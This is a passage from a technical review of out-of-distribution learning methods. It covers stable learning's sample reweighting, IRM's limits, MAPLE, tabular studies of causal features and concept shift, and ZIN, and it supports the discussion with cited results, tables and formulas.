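The first mismatch protects StableNet less than it seems to, because in the linear case the weights need not settle as long as the training error reaches zero. The second is more important, because the features hardly change during training in the theorem's very wide networks, whereas StableNet is supposed to work by changing them. As for training time, a pretrained ResNet-18 may well fit the roughly 10,000 pictures in PACS almost perfectly in 30 epochs, but that is far fewer than the 1,000 epochs in Byrd and Lipton's experiment.

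So the theorem does not strictly cover StableNet, but it does give a reason to expect StableNet's advantage to fade with longer training. StableNet's three-point lead on NICO++ when contexts were misleading suggests that its sample weights still had some effect when training stopped. One could test this directly by training StableNet and a plain network for hundreds more epochs, with several strengths of weight decay, and checking whether their predictions converge.

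### The cost in data

Weights that do have an effect make the data go less far. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. For the 100 pictures divided 40/10/10/40, it is 64. If the division is 49/1/1/49, the two rare pictures get a weight of 25 each and the effective sample size drops to about 8. Everything the model learns about dogs indoors then comes from one photo.

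*Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (SVI) reports that DWR, the group's linear method, could reduce the effective sample size to a tenth of the actual sample size. In those simulations, the stable features were strongly correlated with each other, and much of DWR's reweighting went toward removing these harmless correlations.

Full independence is almost impossible to achieve in a finite sample, so SVI does not require it. It adds a sparsity penalty, a term that grows with each feature the model uses, to remove unstable features whose remaining coefficients are small. A theorem for the lasso, a linear regression with such a penalty, shows that it selects the right features as the sample grows if the links between stable and unstable features are weak enough. The linear version of SVI also estimates the probability $p_i$ that feature $i$ is stable, and multiplies the covariance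 of features $i$ and $j$ by $1-p_ip_j$ before trying to remove it. If both probabilities are 0.9, the factor is 0.19, so the method largely leaves that correlation alone.

With 1,000 simulated examples, DWR's average error across test environments was 0.586, worse than the 0.435 of ordinary least squares, while SVI reached 0.356.

In 2025, Yu and colleagues tried the simpler remedy of learning the weights ten times from different random starting points and averaging the results. For DWR, averaging is valid if the weights also keep every feature's mean at zero. Each covariance is then a weighted sum, so if it is zero under each set of weights, it is also zero under their average. Averaging also makes the weights more even, which raises the effective sample size.

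The two remedies can be compared on the same simulated non-linear data, which has 25,000 examples and a strong spurious correlation. SRDO is the group's classifier-based weighting method.

| Method | Average error | Spread across environments |
|---|---|---|
| Plain small network | 0.498 | 0.312 |
| SRDO | 0.469 | 0.203 |
| Sparsity penalty without weights | 0.208 | 0.076 |
| SRDO with averaged weights | 0.201 | 0.046 |
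| SVI, non-linear version | 0.126 | 0.002 |
| SVI with averaged weights | 0.121 | 0.002 |

SRDO's weights alone barely helped. The sparsity penalty alone gave most of the improvement, and combining the two did better still. Averaging more than halved SRDO's error but helped DWR less. In a linear test with 1,000 examples and strongly correlated stable features, it lowered DWR's error from 0.600 to 0.507, which was still worse than least squares at 0.393. Averaging also could not help with the 49/1/1/49 pictures, because weights that make the four groups count equally are already as even as they can be.

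Nearly all these tests used small models on tables of ready-made features, and Colored MNIST was the only image task. StableNet's problem is much harder. ResNet-18 represents each image with 512 features, which form 130,816 pairs. With five random functions per feature, each pair has 25 covariances, so StableNet has to bring about 3.3 million covariances to zero. It can adjust only the sample weights in the current batch, usually a few hundred at most. This can weaken the dependence between features, but it can hardly come close to the independence that the theorems of Xu, Zhang and colleagues require.

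### Invariance methods

Invariance methods such as IRM go after spurious features with domain labels in place of sample weights. IRM splits a model into a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $\beta$ on top of it. Given $E$ training domains, its practical version minimises

$$\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left[R^e(\Phi,\beta)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_{\beta}R^e(\Phi,\beta)\rVert^2\right],$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in domain $e$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient $\nabla_\beta R^e$ is zero when no small change to the classifier would improve it in that domain. A low penalty thus means that one classifier is close to optimal in every domain at once. The hope is that a spurious feature will fail this test, because its link to the answer differs between domains.

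Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show that a predictor that uses spurious features can satisfy IRM's condition, even with unlimited data from each domain. In their model, some features relate to the label in the same way in every domain, while $d_e$ others relate to it in ways that vary. In the linear case, the invariant predictor is IRM's best solution only when the number of training domains, $E$, is greater than $d_e$. Otherwise, a predictor that also uses the varying features can satisfy the condition with lower training error, so IRM selects it.

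Suppose there are two spurious cues with equal noise, and a cue's strength is how far its average moves with the label. The strengths are 3 and 1 in the first domain, and 1 and 3 in the second. Each cue alone is unstable, but their sum has a strength of 4 in both domains, so IRM accepts it as invariant. In a third domain where both strengths are 1, the sum would have a strength of 2 and would no longer be invariant. Experiments on PACS train on only three domains, though pictures surely vary in more than two irrelevant ways.

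Extra training domains do not guarantee that IRM will work in the non-linear case. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to the training domains, and all the features elsewhere. The share of training inputs on which it uses all the features shrinks exponentially with $d_e$. For one choice of the theorem's constants, this share is at most $e^{-d_e/8}$, or about four in a million when $d_e=100$, so IRM's penalty is almost zero. But in a domain far enough from all the training domains, the predictor behaves like ERM on nearly every input, and if the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough, it is almost always wrong. The theorem shows that IRM's objective does not rule out such a predictor, but not that ordinary training would find it.

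In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found that the practical version of IRM can miss the invariance and generalise worse than ERM, even in simpler settings that closely follow IRM's own motivating examples. They also found it extremely sensitive to the particular sample it is trained on.

Overparameterisation also makes the invariance penalty ineffective, however many domains there are. A network that fits every training picture almost perfectly has almost no loss in any domain, so its gradients and the penalty are close to zero, even though it may still rely on the background. These problems don't count directly against stable learning, which uses no such penalty and does not need several domains.

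### Choosing weights on held-out data

*Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces MAPLE, a method that tries to avoid this overfitting. An inner loop trains a network on weighted examples. An outer loop then measures how well the network meets an OOD criterion, such as IRM's objective, on held-out data and adjusts the weights to improve the score. Memorising the training pictures no longer makes the penalty disappear, because the outer loop computes it on other pictures. Cui co-wrote the paper, but MAPLE, unlike StableNet, doesn't try to make features independent, so its results provide little evidence about StableNet's way of choosing weights.

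MAPLE produced large gains on CIFARMNIST, which pairs photos with digits that act as a spurious cue. A ResNet-18 reached 39.5% accuracy with ERM, 51.3% with IRM and 82.9% with MAPLE, which used the same IRM criterion. A network trained without the spurious cue reached 83.7%.

Zhou and colleagues also measured accuracy on the group of pictures that each method classified least accurately. On Waterbirds, where most birds appear against a typical background, ERM scored 72.6% on that group and MAPLE 91.7%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour and blond men are rare, the figures were 47.2% and 88.0%. GroupDRO did about as well as MAPLE (91.4% and 88.9%) but, unlike MAPLE, it needs group labels for the training pictures. MAPLE had lower average accuracy than ERM, with 92.9% against 97.3% on Waterbirds and 89.0% against 95.6% on CelebA.

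Zhou and colleagues argue that MAPLE resists overfitting because it searches over sample weights, which are far fewer than a network's parameters. Their bound on the error contains no term for network size, but it grows with the number of possible weightings. Their IRM experiments hold out a tenth of the data. With that split, even if each training example can take only two weights, the bound exceeds $3.5M$, where $M$ is the largest possible difference in the criterion between any two held-out sets, so the bound guarantees nothing.

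These results seem to conflict with Zhai and colleagues' theorem, since both GroupDRO and MAPLE's inner loop are forms of reweighting. The known explanation for GroupDRO is that its developers recommend a strong L2 penalty or early stopping, and the theorem covers neither. MAPLE avoids the conflict differently, by limiting how many training examples it keeps and setting the weights of the rest to zero. Deleting examples can change the solution that even an overparameterised model reaches.

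## Do real data contain stable features that can be found?

Sample weights can steer a model towards stable features only if the data contain some. The debate often conflates three questions: whether the data contain stable features, whether those features cause the outcome, and whether anyone can identify them from the training data. A symptom does not cause a disease, but it may predict the disease equally well in every hospital. A cause may also have different effects in different places. Smaller classes, for example, seem to have helped pupils much more in Tennessee than in California. And a feature can be stable even if nothing in the training data distinguishes it from an unstable one.

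### Do causes predict better in new places?

In theory, if the features can change in any way but the mechanism that turns causes into outcomes stays the same, a model of that mechanism has the lowest possible worst-case error over all such changes. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether predicting from causes helps with ordinary data. Their 16 classification tasks use tabular data about people, with targets such as diabetes, unemployment or voting. Fourteen of the tasks come from the benchmark in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023).

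Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, drawing on published research and a medical practitioner's advice. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. The larger "arguably causal" set adds features that plausibly affect the outcome, or that both affect it and are affected by it. Anti-causal features are consequences of the outcome. In the diabetes task, they classified 4 of the 25 features as causal, including education and former smoking. The arguably causal set has 17 features, including obesity and diet, and 6 features, such as high blood pressure, are anti-causal. In the hospital mortality task, they classified only 5 of 7,491 features as causal.

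They then trained 42,000 models of many kinds, tuned them on data from the training domains, and compared the best ones for each set of features. In all 16 tasks, the models with all the features had the highest accuracy, or were within error bars of it, both inside and outside the training domains. The arguably causal features also did at least as well as the strictly causal ones. In seven tasks, models limited to the strictly causal features mostly just predicted the more common answer.

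Models that used only the causal features were less accurate, and they generally did not make up for it with a smaller drop in accuracy in a new domain. The drop was significantly smaller with all the features than with the causal ones in seven tasks. It was smaller with the causal features only for hospital mortality, where the causal models simply predicted the majority answer. With the arguably causal features, the drop was indistinguishable from that of the full set in 15 tasks, so part of the case against causal features comes from how few of them the strict list contains.

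Specialised causal methods didn't help either. Eight tasks had enough training domains to run IRM and four related methods, and none of these methods beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms that try to discover causes from data usually returned nothing. The PC algorithm, a classic example, returned causes in 4 of 14 tasks. For unemployment, it selected the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is a result of unemployment.

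The hand sorting surely contains mistakes, so Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to see whether these mattered. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of the features in each task. The conclusion held in every task except ASSISTments, which is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. Models did better in new domains on this task without the feature that records which skill the question tests. Since the skill clearly affects the answer, this exception doesn't support the idea that causal features generalize better.

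Nastl and Hardt dispute how often the theory's assumptions hold, not the theory itself. In their own simulations, causal features predicted better than the full set only after a strong shift. They also suggest that using all features works because, if the domains are reweighted versions of one another, the best classifier for one is the best for all. This is true when the weights depend only on the features, that is, under pure covariate shift.

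### Causes that shift and consequences that don't

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied using Nastl and Hardt's plots of concept shift for the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models. Many features on the causal list were among those that had shifted most, including place of birth and race in the income task, and age in the task on public health insurance. Many non-causal features had hardly shifted. The model with all the features therefore had more stable features to use, so it is unsurprising that it did better.

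Machlanski and colleagues added a simulation in which the outcome is

$$y=ax+s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r}+\text{noise}.$$

They call $x$ causal and the features in $\mathbf{r}$ non-causal, and set $s=1$ in training. The model with all the features predicts better if $s$ stays at 1, and the model with only $x$ predicts better if $s$ flips to −1. For instance, suppose $\mathbf{r}$ is a single feature, unrelated to $x$, with coefficient 1, and both this feature and the noise have variance 1. The model with only $x$ then has a mean squared error of 2 for either value of $s$, while the full model has an error of 1 when $s=1$ and 5 when $s=-1$.

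The simulation is weaker evidence about causes than it seems, because both $x$ and $\mathbf{r}$ enter the equation for $y$ in the same way, and the only relevant difference is that one coefficient changes sign. It shows that stable features outperform unstable ones when the shift is large, whatever their causal role.

The two sides disagree about how to interpret a cause whose relationship with the outcome changes between domains. Machlanski and colleagues hold that causal mechanisms should not vary between domains, so such a variable must be mislabelled as a cause or affected by something unmeasured. Nastl and Hardt point to social science, where causal effects commonly vary from place to place. Ordinary tabular data can hardly settle the disagreement, because relevant variables are nearly always missing. The disagreement may not matter much for prediction, because on either view the causes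 recorded in such data are not reliably stable, and the plots that reveal the unstable ones require data from the test domain.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, blame hidden confounders, which are unmeasured variables that affect both the features and the outcome. In their simulation, $Y$ rises with $X$ inside every domain, but the average of a hidden variable differs between domains, so a regression on the pooled data has a negative slope. Adding a feature that reflects the hidden variable but has no effect on $Y$ improves predictions in new domains. This is a plausible reason why non-causal features helped Nastl and Hardt's models.

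Their experiments on TableShift data also qualify Nastl and Hardt's result. The table gives average percentage accuracy outside the training domains. XGBoost builds an ensemble of decision trees, and VREx penalises differences in loss between domains.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Plain neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
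| GroupDRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

For three of the five methods, the arguably causal features did better than the full set, though the differences are small. Reddy and colleagues also averaged over random settings, whereas Nastl and Hardt tuned theirs. Even so, using every feature evidently isn't best for every method.

Reddy and colleagues (ICLR 2026) also measured "sign consistency", which is how often a quantity moves in the helpful direction when a larger set of features improves accuracy. Estimated concept shift fell in 89% to 94% of such cases, depending on the method, which suggests that the extra features made the relationship between the features and the answer more stable. But the estimates are hard to trust, because they come to about 2 for seven of the eight datasets. They measure how much information the domain gives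 about a yes-or-no answer once the features are known, and that cannot exceed 1 bit.

None of this work tested StableNet or DWR. Stable learning aims to find the minimal stable set, which includes any symptom that adds to what the other features predict. It was never presented as a way to find causes. Nastl and Hardt's results count against methods that keep only causes, but they are compatible with stable learning's aim. A greater threat to stable learning is that its covariate-shift condition may fail.

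### How often does the relationship itself change?

Cui helped to measure this in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The paper compares 22 algorithms in more than 86,000 configurations, using five datasets from the American census and traffic records. Its seven main settings cover 169 pairs of training and test domains, mostly different states or cities.

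To divide a drop in accuracy between the two kinds of shift, they compare the domains on a shared population. If an input $x$ has density $p(x)$ in the training domain and $q(x)$ in the test domain, its density in the shared population is proportional to

$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which is large only where both domains have many examples. They then take the model's error on this population with the test domain's answers and subtract its error with the training domain's answers. Since the inputs are the same in both cases, the difference is due to concept shift. The rest of the drop comes from covariate shift. The table shows the results for XGBoost in one example of each setting.

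| Task | Training → test | Drop in accuracy (points) | Due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe road accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
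| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income above $50,000 | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues created the covariate shift in the last row artificially, by changing the mix of ages, because the natural shifts were mainly concept shifts. Concept shift explained over half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, though the paper's introduction gives the share as 80%. Both figures cover only shifts that reduced accuracy substantially, so concept shift may be less dominant among shifts in general.

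The comparison directly tested stable learning because it included DWR. Liu and colleagues applied DWR's weights to XGBoost and grouped it with five other weighting methods. As a group, these methods did not clearly improve on plain XGBoost across the seven settings. The theory gives little reason to expect an improvement, since six of the settings include concept shift and weights matter less for a model as flexible as XGBoost. But prediction models are typically used on tables like these, so the result limits where DWR can be expected to help.

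One case suggests that a stable relationship may exist even when the available features don't capture it. Between California and Puerto Rico, the relationship changed most for graduates in fields such as management and education. Liu and colleagues suspected that language was the reason, since these jobs depend on communication and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. When they added each person's English proficiency from the census, XGBoost's accuracy dropped by about 2 points instead of about 10. Adding the same feature brought no significant improvement from California to South Dakota. So which feature was missing depended on the destination, and they found this one by examining data from Puerto Rico, which an OOD method isn't supposed to have.

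Liu and colleagues expect concept shift to be rarer in images, because the pixels usually contain what a person needs to assign the label. That is reasonable, but in the NICO++ paper, Cui's group estimated heavy concept shift in older image datasets. The covariate-shift condition is more plausible for images than for tables, where it often fails. However, stable learning's theorems cover its linear methods, which suit tables, and not StableNet, its method for images.

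In 2025 the same four researchers enlarged the study and renamed it *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*. It now covers eight datasets, 172 pairs of domains and 45 methods. Concept shift was still the most common kind of shift, and robust algorithms did no better than ordinary ones. Many of the robust algorithms were forms of distributionally robust optimization, which trains for the worst case among distributions close to the training data. Wang and colleagues found that the performance of these methods depended more on the underlying model and its settings than on how they defined "close".

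### Finding stable features without domain labels

Even when a stable feature is present, the training data may not be enough to identify it. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022), which Cui co-wrote, gives an example with handwritten digits, where the answer is 0 or 1 and the two clues are shape and colour. The data mix two equally large domains, but nobody has recorded which domain each digit came from. The table shows how often each clue matches the answer under two possible explanations of the same data.

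| Explanation | Clue | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is stable | Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| | Colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Colour is stable | Shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| | Colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Under both explanations, the two clues are right together in 63.75% of cases and wrong together in 3.75%, and the frequencies of the other combinations also match. No algorithm can therefore distinguish the explanations using the mixed data alone, however many examples it gets. Domain labels make it easy, because only one clue's accuracy varies between the domains. Lin and colleagues prove that for any such mixture containing spurious features, another process produces the same distribution with different invariant features.

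They also built both versions as image datasets. EIIL, a method that guesses the domains from the behaviour of an ordinary model, scored 67.2% in a new domain when shape was stable and 17.8% when colour was. IRM, which was given the true domain labels, scored 66.4% when shape was stable and 84.7% when colour was.

This is compatible with the theorem of Xu and colleagues, under which weights learned from a single environment can find the minimal stable set, because "stable" has a different meaning in each result. In the digits example, colour adds information even when the shape is known. When the shape indicates a 1, the answer is 1 in 94% of cases where the colour agrees and in only 35% where it doesn't. The minimal stable set therefore contains both shape and colour, and the best prediction from the two always matches the colour. That prediction is right 85% of the time in the training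 data, but only 10% of the time in a new domain where colour matches the answer in 10% of cases.

The reversal is a concept shift, so it doesn't refute the theorem of Xu and colleagues, but it does show that stable learning removes an unreliable feature only if that feature adds no information beyond the other features. In the dogs and cats example, weighting eliminates the background because it is redundant once the shape of the animal is known.

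The impossibility result has more serious consequences for Heterogeneous Risk Minimization (HRM), which Cui's group published in 2021. HRM was meant to learn invariant features from mixed data by alternately sorting the examples into likely domains and looking for features that work equally well in all of them. Lin and colleagues point out that HRM relies on an unstated assumption that the spurious features differ more between the inferred groups than the causal ones do, which nothing in the data guarantees. In their simulations of a correlation that changed over time, HRM scored about 50%, no better than chance.

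Their own method, ZIN, needs some additional information $Z$ about each example, such as when or where someone collected it. A function $\rho(Z)$ divides the examples among $K$ groups. ZIN then solves

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\;R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[R_k(\omega,\Phi)-R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ selects or computes the features, $\omega$ is a classifier shared by all groups, and $\omega_k$ is a classifier fitted to group $k$ alone. $R$ is the average loss over all the data and $R_k$ the loss in group $k$. The bracket measures how much a group would gain from having its own classifier. The maximisation looks for the division in which this gain is largest, and the minimisation looks for features that leave little to gain even then.

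Two conditions determine whether this works. First, once the invariant features are known, no grouping based on $Z$ can further help predict the answer. Second, for every spurious feature, there must be a grouping based on $Z$ where the feature's relationship to the answer differs between groups. Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient under some further assumptions, and that ZIN picks the wrong features if either condition fails. The proof covers some linear representations and selection among given features, but not deep networks in general.

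In the first simulation, where the spurious correlation changed halfway through, ZIN reached 87.5% using time as $Z$, while IRM reached 87.6% using the true periods. Lin and colleagues also used real house prices, training on homes built up to 1950 and testing on newer ones, with the year of construction as $Z$. The mean squared error was 0.476 for ordinary training, 0.462 for HRM and 0.334 for ZIN. Giving HRM the year as well lowered its average error to 0.422 and slightly raised its worst error, but Lin and colleagues describe its results as worse overall.

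Choosing $Z$ takes knowledge that isn't in the data. In a test of recognising types of land cover outside the training continents, ZIN reached 66.1% with location as $Z$ and 62.5% with climate, against 58.3% for ordinary training. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that climate itself helps to predict land cover, which violates the first condition. Checking that condition directly would require already knowing the invariant features. In practice, someone has to judge from background knowledge how $Z$ relates to the answer, so ZIN needs a causal assumption in place of domain labels.

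### A weaker kind of stability

Cui's group has since tried a weaker requirement than strict invariance. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Distributional Stability among Sub-populations*, argue that strict invariance requires strong assumptions about the number and quality of training domains. Their alternative, distributional stability, measures how much the relationship between features and answer varies among sub-populations of at least a chosen size. This makes stability a matter of degree, whereas strict invariance either holds or does not. Their algorithm, stable risk minimization, tries to reduce this variation. They also derive a bound on the error under distribution shifts, given an added assumption about what can be learned.

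Unlike the original theory of stable learning, this approach addresses concept shift directly. It also fits the census data better, because it can keep a feature whose relationship with the outcome varies somewhat between groups. But variation among sub-populations in the training data helps with a new domain only if the new domain varies in similar ways. Data from California might contain too few people with poor English to show what would go wrong in Puerto Rico.

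The group still works on sample weights, as in the 2025 paper by Yu and colleagues, but some of its recent work starts from the distribution shift instead of the algorithm. In a 2025 talk, *Generalizable Machine Learning via Inductive Modeling of Distribution Shifts*, Jiashuo Liu presented joint work with Cui and others on three tools. One evaluates a model's stability, another finds the regions of the data where the model is at risk, and the third diagnoses why its performance has dropped.
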